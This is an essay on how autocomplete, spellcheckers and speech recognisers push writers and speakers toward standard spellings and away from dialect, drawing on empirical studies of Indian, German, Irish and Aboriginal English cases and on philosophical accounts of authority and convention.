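Autocomplete can influence a text earlier, while the writer is still deciding what to say. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this on 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short pieces in English, one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 65 participants to get suggestions from GPT-4o, which proposed up to ten words at a time. Writers could press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing.

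With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The researchers then compared each group's writing with suggestions to the other group's writing without them. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards American style more than they moved American writing towards Indian style, though both effects were small.

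Some of the extra similarity was almost inevitable, because the same program, GPT-4o, supplied 53 percent of the text in the Indian essays and 42 percent in the American ones.

In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained a simple program to guess whether a writer was Indian or American. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 percent without suggestions to 83.5 percent with them. For the emails alone, where writers had little reason to mention foods such as biryani, it fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 percent of the time, so with suggestions the program could hardly tell the two groups' emails apart. The email test used only one email per person, but the drop is large.

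The researchers ran a grammar checker over all the texts and found that errors fell by about the same amount in both countries, so better grammar doesn't seem to be the explanation. The content changed in places. People who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who had suggestions wrote more about family gatherings and joy. No Indian chose sushi as a favourite food without suggestions, but it appeared in three essays written with them. The model's first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi.

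Indian writers finished 35 percent faster with suggestions, which is a good reason to keep using them even if their style changes. But the experiment ended with the last task, so it didn't test whether anyone wrote differently the next day without help. It didn't measure spelling either. Suggestions may affect spelling more than style, because a writer who accepts a suggested word nearly always accepts its spelling.

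### What dialect writers get back

Chatbots usually answer in a standard variety even when the user writes in another one. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier test of ChatGPT with eight non-standard varieties of English. The replies had at least 84 percent fewer features of the user's variety than the messages, and over 96 percent fewer for Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English. Native speakers also found the replies more condescending than replies to standard English, and more likely to reflect a misunderstanding of the message.

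The misunderstanding and the condescension are plainly bad, but the missing features are harder to judge, because people don't normally expect a stranger to answer them in their own dialect. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that used mainstream English to one that imitated theirs. They also warn that imitation can turn into caricature or help outsiders pose as members of a community.

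People might also change how they write if software treats them worse for it. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave models matching sentences in Standard German and seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic. Every model linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and the same bias affected the models' decisions. According to Oldenhof and colleagues, the adjectives included "uneducated" and "careless", and the decisions included simulated hiring. The bias was stronger when the researchers told the models a person spoke dialect than when they only showed them a sentence in it.

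Oldenhof and colleagues studied Straattaal ("street language"), an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Papiamento and Moroccan languages. They gave similar tests to 83 Dutch speakers and a range of models, and both groups strongly associated Straattaal with people from migrant families. The association is not in itself a penalty, since the variety emerged among the children of migrants. But it was stronger in larger and newer models, which suggests that the problem won't disappear as models improve.

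German and Dutch each have a powerful standard that everyone learns at school, so a model trained on their texts can learn plenty of prejudice against dialect. Neither study shows what would happen in a language such as Kurdish, where neither side of a spelling dispute is considered to be writing dialect.

### Did software kill "which"?

None of this shows that a tool has changed how a whole population writes. Such a change should be easiest to find in English, because so many people have used the same grammar checker for so long. Starting with Word 97, Microsoft Word underlined suspected grammatical mistakes in green as people typed. The linguist Anne Curzan argued in *Fixing English* (2014) that this checker had become a powerful influence on usage and that language historians had paid it too little attention.

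Good writers have long used both "the car which broke down" and "the car that broke down". Many American style guides allow only *that* in such sentences, and Microsoft Word's grammar checker enforced the same rule with a green underline. *Which* has since become rarer, and the checker is a plausible cause.

But the shift from *which* to *that* was well under way before Word 97 existed. In *Which-hunting and the Standard English Relative Clause* (2015), Lars Hinrichs, Benedikt Szmrecsanyi and Axel Bohmann examined 16,868 relative clauses from British and American texts published between 1961 and 1992. They found a large shift to *that*, with American writers in the lead.

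They found that several causes together led writers to replace *which* with *that*. Published writing was becoming more like speech, in which *that* is more common. British writers were following American ones, and style guides and editors favoured *that*. Texts that followed the rule about *which* also tended to avoid the passive voice, which editors also dislike, but they didn't follow other traditional rules more closely. So rules probably did help, mainly where they favoured a change that was already happening.

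Word's grammar checker may have sped up the change after 1997, but this would be very hard to prove. Its rules came from the same tradition as the style guides, so text by a writer who follows the software looks just like text by one who follows a strict editor. Published texts also pass through editors, who use Word themselves. And Word spread so widely that there is no obvious group of similar writers who didn't use it.

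A better test is possible in Norway, where different schools use different programs. In March 2026, Word marked none of the rare Nynorsk forms, while Docs marked about 30 percent of them. Researchers could track whether pupils who use Docs give up the forms it marks faster than pupils who use Word. They should also look at handwritten work, to see whether pupils have changed their habits or are only avoiding red lines on screen.

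They would have to allow for dialect, since some permitted forms come more naturally in some parts of the country. They would also have to allow for the pressure on Nynorsk, which Språkrådet, in its annual report for 2025, describes as strong in schools, universities and government. Pupils who switch to Bokmål altogether will stop using rare Nynorsk forms whichever program they have.

For Central Kurdish, where several projects rely on the same normalising program, researchers might struggle to find two tools that disagree.

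## What does speech recognition do to dialects?

A speech recogniser has to choose a spelling for every word, because the speaker hasn't typed one. If the speaker uses a dialect, the recogniser often has to choose between writing the dialect and writing the standard language.

Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, tested speech recognisers on bedtime stories that Bavarian radio had broadcast for young children. In one story, a character speaking the dialect of Middle Franconia threatens to show the others "wo da Bartl an Most hoid", which means roughly "what's what" (literally "where Barthel fetches the cider"). Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, transcribed the phrase as "wo der Badl den Most holt".

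Whisper wrote the name *Bartl* as *Badl*. It recognised the other words but wrote them in Standard German, with *holt* for *hoid*. *Badl* is an error that a better recogniser would avoid. But people use both *hoid* and *holt*, so a program that always writes *holt* determines which form appears in the transcript. Replacing *hoid* is the clearer case of arbitration, and better software may only make it more consistent. Recognition errors can still harm a dialect if its speakers encounter them more often than other people do and change how they speak in response.

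### Word error rate

The usual measure of a speech recogniser, word error rate (WER), doesn't distinguish between these two effects. The tester compares the program's output with a reference, which is a transcript that a person has written or checked, and calculates

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the program replaced with other words (substitutions), D is the number it left out (deletions), I is the number it added (insertions), and N is the number of words in the reference.

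Suppose the reference transcript is "Two Blak artists from Gadigal Country are painting this wall". Some Indigenous Australians deliberately use the spelling *Blak*, and the name of the Gadigal people of the Sydney area is also spelled *Cadigal*. A recogniser that writes *Black* and *Cadigal* makes two substitutions in ten words, so its word error rate (WER) is 20 percent, even though it recognised every spoken word correctly. The sentence is invented, but *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) gives both pairs of spellings as acceptable variation that WER penalises. Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words would reduce the penalty but not remove it.

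One solution is to write several references and use whichever gives the lowest WER. If a second reference has *Black* and *Cadigal*, the recogniser's WER falls to zero. But a program that writes *Blak* and *Cadigal* needs a third, and covering every combination of ten words with two spellings each would take 1,024 references. Keeping one reference and listing the accepted spellings of each word is more practical.

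Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, made such lists for 22 languages. A language model suggested the variants, and 61 native speakers corrected them. On Tamil, the team's own recogniser had a WER of 27.0 percent by the usual method and 17.2 percent with the lists. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure fell from 44.4 to 21.5 percent. The lists narrowed the gap between the two systems from 17.4 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of Gemini's apparent disadvantage on Tamil came from spelling.

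The researchers also found that the language model's uncorrected lists gave similar scores. A team with little money might therefore skip the native speakers and use the model alone, and its output would then determine which spellings count as acceptable. For dialectal Arabic, *WERd* (2017) relied on what people write and collected 11 million pairs of spelling variants from tweets, but few small languages have that many tweets.

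Accepting several spellings is the right way to test whether a program recognized the speaker's words. But it also hides when a program settles a disputed spelling, because a program that always writes *Black* gets the same score as one that writes *Blak* for the people who prefer it. To detect the difference, a tester would also have to count how often each accepted spelling appears in the output.

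### Who gets misheard

The best-known figures on mishearing come from a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. As *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts, the gap persisted when the two groups said identical phrases, so the main problem was pronunciation rather than choice of words.

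Today's recognisers make fewer mistakes, but the gap between Black and white speakers remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on recordings of Americans who had all read the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models, and the gap with white speakers was statistically significant in eight. The most accurate model had a WER of 8.5 percent for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. Both rates are far lower than in 2020, though reading short prompts aloud is an easier test than an interview. The Black speakers' rate is about three times the white speakers' rate, compared with slightly under twice in 2020.

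The ratio alone can mislead, however. The model with the smallest ratio was an older one that did badly for everyone, with a WER of 41.6 percent for Black speakers. A user would be better off with a less equal model that made fewer errors.

Five of the nine models used a large language model to turn sound into text. Since such models learn mostly from standard written English, the researchers suspected that they might widen the racial gap, but they didn't. This is good news about mishearing, but the study was a poor test of whether the models convert dialect into standard English, because the speakers read from prompts and couldn't use their own grammar or vocabulary.

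Speech recognition errors can also produce convincing sentences that a reader who hasn't heard the recording would have no reason to doubt. The largest version of Whisper tested did worse on Indian accents than the smallest, partly because it added words nobody had said. It turned advice to "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens".

### Do people change how they speak?

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke so that the technology would understand them. One said that it usually helped to speak clearly and avoid slang.

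That percentage doesn't apply to African Americans in general, because the researchers recruited only people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed a larger group, 215 speakers of various American dialects. In Atlanta, where most participants were Black, 58 percent said they changed how they spoke or switched to another variety when a device failed to understand them. At the other three sites, which used a more detailed questionnaire, 71 percent said they slowed down and 60 percent said they changed their words or phrases. One participant from the Gulf Coast described using a "white voice" to get a quick answer from Siri.

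Some of these adjustments, such as slowing down or speaking louder, don't require people to give up any dialect features. Mengesha and colleagues mention an experiment in which people lengthened their vowels after Siri misheard them, a change that isn't typical of any regional dialect. Both studies also relied on self-reports, and neither tested whether participants later spoke differently to family or friends. People have long changed their speech for bosses and teachers without losing their dialect at home.

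The emotional effect is easier to establish. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," one person in Atlanta told Liang and Wassink. Some people blamed themselves even though they knew the technology hadn't been made with them in mind. Half of the 215 participants said they sometimes stopped using the technology when it failed. An American who gives up on a voice assistant can still type in English, but a speaker of a small language might switch to a larger language that the device understands and stop using the small language for that task.

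Three quarters of the participants were willing to give voice recordings to improve the technology, so a lack of volunteers is probably not the main obstacle to better data.

### Equal hours for three Irish dialects

The obvious way to reduce recognition errors is to train on equal amounts of each dialect. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin tried this for Irish, which has three main dialects (Ulster, Connacht and Munster) and no spoken standard. *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language* (Lonergan, Qian and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on about 143 hours of speech, divided almost equally among the dialects, with a few hours from non-native speakers. The model's word error rate was 26.3 percent for Ulster speakers, 23.7 percent for Connacht and 20.0 percent for Munster.

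These rates are high partly because the researchers left out the language model that would normally help a recogniser choose likely words. Irish text collections don't record which dialect each text is in, so a language model could have favoured one dialect without anyone knowing.

Equal amounts of data gave unequal results partly because some of the dialects are more alike than others. Connacht lies between Munster and Ulster. Adding 30 hours of Munster speech to a smaller model helped Connacht speakers about as much as adding 30 hours of Connacht speech. Ulster speakers benefited much more from Ulster recordings than from recordings of either other dialect.

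| Training data for the smaller model | Ulster WER | Connacht WER | Munster WER | All speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 53.5 hours | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% | 33.8% |
| Plus 30 hours of Ulster | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| Plus 30 hours of Connacht | 34.9% | 28.8% | 26.3% | 30.4% |
| Plus 30 hours of Munster | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% | 29.1% |

Adding speech from Ulster, the dialect the system recognized worst, worked best. It narrowed the gap between Ulster and Munster from 6.7 to 5.2 points and produced the lowest overall error rate. Adding Munster speech instead widened the gap to 10.9 points. The fairest choice won't always be the most accurate, but a team can find out by testing each dialect separately before paying for more recordings.

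Irish results also depend on how the tester treats spelling. *BlasBench* (2026), a newer test of Irish recognisers, converts dialect spellings to a common form before scoring so they don't count as errors. Even so, Microsoft's recogniser had a WER of 22.2 percent on one set of read speech and 57.5 percent on a set of more natural speech.

### Dialect speech in standard spelling

Blaschke and colleagues could study conversion as well as mishearing because they had two reference transcripts for each dialect recording. One was in Standard German, and the other used an improvised spelling that followed the dialect pronunciation, since the Bavarian dialects have no widely used orthography. The recordings totaled about four hours and came from all seven regions of Bavaria.

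The best model, the third large version of Whisper, had a word error rate of 31 percent when it turned dialect speech into Standard German, compared with 9 percent for Standard German speech. Its transcripts of the dialect recordings were closer to the Standard German reference than to the dialect reference, as were those of nearly all the other versions of Whisper.

Two other families of models stayed closer to the dialect when the researchers compared individual letters. These models turn sounds into letters fairly directly, whereas Whisper includes a component that works like a language model. The developers had trained both kinds on Standard German and, as far as the researchers knew, on no German dialect. A model's design therefore seems to affect how much dialect survives in the transcript. A team that chose Whisper for its low error rate, the lowest of the models, would also get more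 standard spelling, perhaps without realising it.

The researchers examined 305 sentences word by word. Whisper usually standardised words that differed from Standard German only in pronunciation or endings, such as *hoid*, but it tended to keep dialect grammar. For example, where Standard German has *Mathildas Geldstück* ("Mathilda's coin"), the Franconian speaker said the equivalent of "the Mathilda her coin", and Whisper kept the construction. When a dialect used a different word altogether, Whisper got it wrong 63 percent of the time.

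The resulting text combines standard spelling with dialect grammar, which probably nobody intended. Some of these combinations are acceptable in informal German, but a test with only a Standard German reference counts them as errors. Part of the 31 percent therefore comes from staying close to what the speaker said, and training a model to lower that figure will tend to remove more of the dialect.

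In German-speaking Switzerland, people speak dialect in most situations but do most of their formal writing in Standard German, so a recogniser that writes Standard German there does what a person taking minutes would do. But training on Swiss data doesn't solve the problem for other dialects. Blaschke and colleagues tested a version of Whisper further trained on Swiss German, and it did worse overall than the original on the Bavarian stories. It was slightly better only at writing Swabian, a dialect related to Swiss German, in dialect spelling.

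In Norway, a program can let users choose between Bokmål and Nynorsk in a menu, but that doesn't settle the choice between optional forms such as *boka* and *boken*. A recogniser that always writes *boken* would produce correct Bokmål, but it would replace a permitted form whenever the speaker says *boka*. Testers could measure this by playing the recogniser recordings of people who say *boka* and counting how often it writes *boken*.

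### When people want the standard

Converting dialect speech into standard text often helps the speaker. *Saar-Voice* (2026), which describes a collection of recordings in the dialect of Saarbrücken, in western Germany, points out that most dialect speakers read the standard language fluently but aren't very good at reading dialect. Someone who dictates a letter to a landlord in that dialect will probably want it written in Standard German.

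Dialect speakers in Saarbrücken already write the standard their recogniser produces. In the Garrusi recordings, however, the recogniser turned one Kurdish variety into the written form of another. Someone who has never learned to write Central Kurdish gets a transcript in another community's written form, which may be hard for them to check.

The purpose of the transcript matters too. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between transcripts for computers and transcripts for people. When someone asks a phone for directions, the program has to reduce many ways of asking to one command, and nobody may read the words. But in a message to a cousin, the speaker's own words can show who they are and how close they are to the cousin. Replacing those words with standard English removes some of that.

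Hutchinson and colleagues describe a project by Google and the University of Western Australia to improve recognition of Aboriginal English, which around 80 percent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak. The project's guidelines tell transcribers to write borrowed words as the speaker said them, with a translation, and to keep the tags *unna* and *inni*, which speakers add to sentences. The guidelines can change as community members comment on new examples.

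Some speakers may not always want this, though. Hutchinson and colleagues ask whether some would rather switch to standard Australian English with machines if it were quicker, and whether they would feel the same about messages to family. They note that there is little research on what Aboriginal English speakers need. Mengesha and colleagues recommend asking African American users how they want their speech transcribed. Until users are asked, a recogniser that keeps both a close transcript and a standard version is safer than one that keeps only the standard, because users can still change their minds.

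### Speech technologists as language managers

In *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, Markl and McNulty (2022) argue that the people who choose the data for speech recognisers are making language policy. They draw on the linguist Bernard Spolsky, who divided language policy into what people do with language, what they believe about it, and attempts to change either, which he called language management. They also borrow the term "language policy arbiter" for a person with disproportionate power over how others create or apply a policy.

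Markl and McNulty begin with companies that train recognisers on recordings of their own customers. Even recordings that represent those customers accurately will underrepresent poorer and older people, who are less likely to own the devices. They repeat an account by a former Apple employee who asked in 2015 why Siri was getting support for Singaporean English but not African American English. A supervisor replied that "Apple products are for the premium market". This is one person's recollection, but it shows how a business decision can become an unwritten language policy.

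Volunteers can avoid some of these problems. Common Voice, a project of the Mozilla Foundation, lets people record sentences and check one another's recordings, and by 2022 it covered 76 languages. But most contributors to the English collection hadn't stated their accent, African American English wasn't among the options, and the Arabic collection included only Standard Arabic.

Researchers were still testing recognisers on American recordings from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most of the speakers in one of these collections worked for Texas Instruments in Dallas. Testers also often reported a single word error rate for all speakers, which can hide poor results for a smaller group. If 90 percent of the words in a test come from a group with an error rate of 5 percent and the rest from a group with a rate of 20 percent, the overall rate is 6.5 percent.

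One objection is that management implies an effort to change something, and most of these people were only trying to build a recogniser. Markl and McNulty reply that a policy can arise from whatever seems convenient or sensible, and that inaction also has effects. Their point about effects is convincing, but their argument stretches the ordinary meaning of "management". In *Defining language and managing its use*, Markl (2025) goes further and treats the programs themselves as a form of language management. The paper's best examples are deliberate, such as call-centre software that monitors how fast employees speak and how much empathy they express. A default that nobody noticed is a weaker example, and whether either kind of management confers authority is a separate question.

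As a remedy, Markl and McNulty propose treating speech data as public infrastructure. Speakers would help design the collections as well as supply recordings, and someone would document and update them. Governments could pay, as those of Iceland and Estonia have done. Companies would still be involved, but developing a recogniser for a dialect would no longer have to be profitable.

Speakers can also build the technology themselves. Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024), in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered*, describe how Te Hiku, a Māori media company in New Zealand, collected and transcribed Māori speech and trained its own recogniser to transcribe its radio archive. Te Hiku refused to sell or license the recordings to outside developers, but OpenAI trained Whisper on more than a thousand hours of Māori from other sources that it didn't describe in detail.

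The proposal deals better with mishearing than with disputed spelling. More recordings from Ulster will help a recogniser transcribe Ulster speech, and hardly anyone in Munster would object. But more recordings can't settle how to write a word when speakers disagree. Markl and McNulty acknowledge that communities may disagree about which accents or writing systems a recogniser should use. As the Mapuche dispute showed, a public body's choice may not end such a dispute.

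## What kind of authority do these systems have?

Suppose a Norwegian pupil types *botnen*, sees a red line under it and changes the word to *bunnen*. Both spellings are correct Bokmål, so the change is unnecessary, but the pupil may trust the program's spelling over their own. A teacher's correction could have the same effect, but a teacher has some authority over a pupil's spelling, and it is less clear that a program does.

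Markl and McNulty argued that developers manage language whether or not they mean to, but people can manage things without having the right to. The kind of authority these systems have may also differ from place to place. Touo, in the Solomon Islands, has two orthographies associated with different churches, and a hypothetical chatbot that wrote Touo would have to use one of them. Jalonke, in Guinea, has hardly any written norm, because only two people ever wrote in the spelling of its primer. A hypothetical speech recogniser for Jalonke might show many speakers their own words in writing for the first time. These cases raise different problems from the pupil's red line.

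### Power and the right to rule

De facto authority is the power to get one's rulings followed, whether or not one has the right to rule. An authority is legitimate when the fact that it made a ruling gives people good reason to follow that ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) adds that people generally obey a de facto authority because many of them believe it is legitimate. A pupil who changes *botnen* because they trust the program fits this description, though one who only wants to get rid of the red line does not quite fit it.

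The words "because they are its rulings" mean that the reason to follow a ruling comes from who made it. If a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a reason to keep to 55, and they would have had the same kind of reason to keep to 50 if it had chosen that. Similarly, a German pupil should write *Fluss* in an exam because the education ministers adopted that spelling, not because *ss* is better than *ß*.

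Philosophers also distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to do something. A doctor's diagnosis has theoretical authority, and a speed limit has practical authority. A dictionary can have both. The Duden has theoretical authority for someone checking how Germans usually spell a word, and it gained practical authority when ministers made it binding in schools.

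### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed an influential test of when practical authority is justified. A person has authority over others if they would probably act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by working things out for themselves. The directives should reflect those reasons. Once a directive exists, it replaces the reasons, so people don't weigh them again.

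How well following these systems serves people can differ from person to person and from subject to subject. An immigrant writing a job application in Norwegian wants to avoid mistakes and finish quickly, and may do best by accepting most of a good spellchecker's corrections. A pupil from a district where people say *botn* may also want to write the way people talk at home. The corrections don't account for that wish, so following them would serve the pupil worse.

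Raz made an exception for choices that people should make for themselves, even if they choose badly. Government psychologists might pick better friends for someone than that person would, but this wouldn't give them authority over the person's friendships. Whether to write in one's own dialect could be such a choice, though how to spell *accommodate* surely isn't.

Another condition is that people must be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises Raz's theory because of this condition, but the condition is useful when applied to software. The same red line appears under real mistakes and under rare but permitted forms, so a pupil cannot tell which lines to trust.

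Raz acknowledged in *The Problem of Authority* that his account might look too thin because it relies on so few ideas. One thing it leaves out is whether people had a say. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the account can't convincingly explain the authority of democratic decisions. Many language disputes are about whether the community had a say, as when the Mapuche leaders complained to Microsoft that nobody had sought their consent.

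### Lewis on conventions

Another way to justify a common spelling is to point to the benefits of everyone doing the same thing. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis set out to explain how people can share rules they never agreed on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and can achieve this in more than one way. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and hardly anyone minds which, provided the others do the same. Language is another of Lewis's examples, since people do best to speak whatever their neighbours speak.

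Roughly, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that everyone would have preferred if the others had followed that instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Spelling seems to be a matter of convention. According to a review by Giudice, the philosopher Andrei Marmor thinks in *Social Conventions* that much less of language is conventional than people suppose, but he counts the relation between script and sound among the conventional parts.

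People in a spelling dispute care which form wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates this kind of problem with two people who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. The same numbers can describe two writers, one who prefers spelling A and one who prefers spelling B. In each box, the first number is the outcome's value to the first writer, and the second is its value to the other.

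| | Second writer uses A | Second writer uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First writer uses A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First writer uses B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Once both use A, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true of B. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and each favours a different writer. If they can't confer, it is also stable for each to choose at random, using their own favourite two times out of three. They then match only four times in nine, and each gets 2/3 on average. If they let one coin toss decide for both, they always match, and each gets 1.5 on average. Even the loser of the toss gets 1, which is more than 2/3.

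### Influence without authority

The simplest answer is that language software has influence but no authority. A supermarket that puts one cereal at eye level changes what people buy, but shoppers don't feel obliged to choose that cereal.

David Enoch's theory of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, supports this answer. For Enoch, exercising authority requires intending to give someone a reason to act, communicating that intention, and intending the reason to depend on the person's recognising that intention. A spellchecker has no intentions. Even if chatbots can have intentions, one that writes A because A was common in its training text isn't trying to give anyone a reason to write A.

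But the red line that writing software puts under a word looks much more like a verdict than a supermarket shelf does. Norway's language council warned that pupils were coming to treat such software as an answer key. If pupils follow the software because they think it is entitled to correct them, it has de facto authority, whatever its makers intended.

A defender of the "only influence" view can reply that people may be wrong about who has authority. Drivers who obey a man in a fake police uniform haven't made him a policeman. This is a good reply about legitimate authority, but the man still has authority in practice, because drivers follow his directions. "Only influence" is a fair description of a chatbot that writes A without comment, but not of a spellchecker that marks a word as wrong in a classroom.

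### An expert on what people write

A large language model has processed more Norwegian text than any dictionary editor could read. If it nearly always writes *bunnen*, that is evidence that most people do too. The model could therefore have theoretical authority about usage, which would help learners.

A model's default output tends to overuse whichever form is already most common, especially at low temperatures. Schneider (2022), in *Multilingualism and AI*, cites a comparison in which human translators translated the English word *picture* as the Spanish *imagen* about 80 percent of the time, while machine translation did so nearly 100 percent of the time. Someone who learned Spanish from the machine translations would hardly know there were alternatives.

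Developers could fix this by showing how often each form occurs instead of only producing the most common one. That would be an improvement, at least if nobody had already normalised the text the figures come from. But users would then be relying on the figures as the authority, and the system's default form would still be a poor guide to how often each form occurs.

Even a perfect expert on usage might have no authority over what people write. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to Raz's test with the example of a financial adviser whose clients would make more money by following instructions. A client may be foolish to ignore the adviser, but doesn't owe the adviser obedience. Raz could reply that the adviser only makes conditional recommendations, such as which shares to buy if you want to be richer. An expert on spelling is in the same position, and can recommend A to people who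 want to write as most others do.

### From "common" to "correct"

"Most texts have A" is a report, "Write A if you want to write like most people" is advice, and "B is wrong" is a ruling. The ruling follows from the report only if people ought to write like most people. Whoever designs a program to underline rare forms has assumed this, probably without thinking about it.

The assumption is often harmless. Hardly anyone defends *teh* as a spelling of *the*, and its rarity in edited text is good evidence that it is a slip. Lewis also argued that conventions tend to become norms. Once nearly everyone writes A, people expect and prefer others to write it too, so they are likely to disapprove of someone who writes B.

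Margaret Gilbert replied that people could follow such a convention without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. *The normativity of Lewis conventions* (Guala, 2013) also concludes, from empirical data, that Lewis's theory misses an important aspect of real conventions. *Norms at play* (Ramberg and Røyneland, 2025) makes a related point about online writing in Norway. It argues that norms aren't simply regularities that a researcher could find by surveying what people do, because people understand one another partly through a shared sense of what they should and shouldn't do. We can't learn whether readers accept B, reject it or have been arguing about it for thirty years just by counting uses of A and B.

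Developers can check for this problem by asking whether a flagged form is misspelled or only less common. *Botnen* is less common but not misspelled, so a program that underlines it as a mistake goes beyond reporting usage and sets a rule. If a developer can't tell whether a form is misspelled, it is probably contested.

### A coordinator

A program might still have practical authority if it solves a coordination problem. Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major factor, perhaps the main one, in making political authorities legitimate. A default that reaches every phone in a community could work like the coin toss between the two writers, because people have a reason to write A if others now write A. Nobody would need to have agreed to the default, since Lewis's conventions don't require an agreement.

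But different spellings cause less trouble than driving on different sides of the road, because people can usually read a spelling they don't use. A Norwegian who writes *boka*, for example, has no trouble reading *boken*. Suppose two writers prefer different spellings, and each gets 2 points for using their own and 1 point for matching the other. If both use the first writer's spelling, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If each uses their own, both get 2. Each writer does best to keep their own spelling whatever the other does, so there is no coordination problem to solve. A common default would just move a point from one writer to the other.

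These numbers are invented, but they may describe the Touo dispute better than the earlier ones do, since neither church group would accept a compromise. The coin also isn't fair, because a default usually follows whichever side has more text online, and that side would win every toss.

Defenders of the coordinator view could reply that some texts, such as road signs and schoolbook titles, do need a single form, so people who prefer B may sometimes have good reason to put up with A. But the need for a common form doesn't favor A over B or give a software company the right to choose between them.

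### The developer behind the default

Any authority may belong to the people who make decisions about these systems rather than to the software itself. People decided which Inuktut characters to leave off the IBM Selectric's typeball, and people chose to keep only one pronunciation of each word in the Kurdish voice system.

Schneider writes that developers use this power for commercial purposes, whereas states that spread a standard language through print and mass schooling wanted their populations to speak alike. Technology companies collect whatever text and speech they can get and treat it as normal use, which makes the data "norm-providing". They don't intend to teach anyone to speak correctly, and a tool is good enough for them if it works, makes money and satisfies its users. But Schneider expects that patterns which are frequent in their data will eventually count as correct.

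This fits voice assistants better than spellcheckers, which are designed to point out mistakes. The article is also exploratory. It draws on interviews and other people's research and doesn't measure whether speakers' ideas of correctness have changed.

A default can result from many people's unrelated choices, without anyone having decided on it. That is a fair excuse until someone tells the company about the problem. Norway's language council has gone through its results with Microsoft, Apple and Google, so if these companies leave the red line under *botnen*, they are now choosing to.

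Power of this kind still isn't legitimate authority. The philosopher Nathan Adams argues that a legitimate authority must not only pass Raz's test but also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's reasons. A developer who has never heard of a dispute can't recognise any responsibility for settling it, so an AI system fails Adams's condition for as long as its role as arbiter is unintended.

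### Users who defer

The authority could also come from users. Adults can usually turn autocorrect off, and millions leave it on. Perhaps they have accepted its authority by doing so, and it would be rather patronising to tell them that they shouldn't have.

This is an argument from tacit consent, which philosophers have long debated in connection with governments. If a chair proposes a meeting date, asks for objections and hears none, the board's silence counts as consent. A. John Simmons argues that silence counts only if everyone understands that it does, knows how and when to respond, and can object without severe consequences. A user who has never heard of spelling B can't consent to A by staying silent. The pupil with the red line probably didn't choose the program either.

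In Lea Brilmayer's version of the example, a window washer swings in and proposes the date. Nobody objects, but the board hasn't agreed to anything, because it wasn't the window washer's place to propose a meeting. Most software companies are in a similar position when they enter a spelling dispute.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tacit consent could create authority where none existed if someone made a clear proposal and invited people to object without fear. A language association could do this by asking its members whether to adopt a keyboard's spelling. Consent could therefore give a system authority, but leaving a default on isn't enough. Each person's consent also covers only their own writing. If millions of private choices make a competing spelling disappear from books and websites, people who never used the software lose it too.

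### The pupil, the churches and the first transcript

The pupil's case is the clearest. Norwegian schools already have an official body that sets language norms, and its rules allow *botnen*. An expert on usage could tell the pupil that the form is rare, but not that it is wrong. Nor is the program needed for coordination, since the official rules already provide that while allowing both forms. By Raz's test, the program may still deserve trust about obvious slips, but it has only de facto authority over permitted forms, not legitimate authority.

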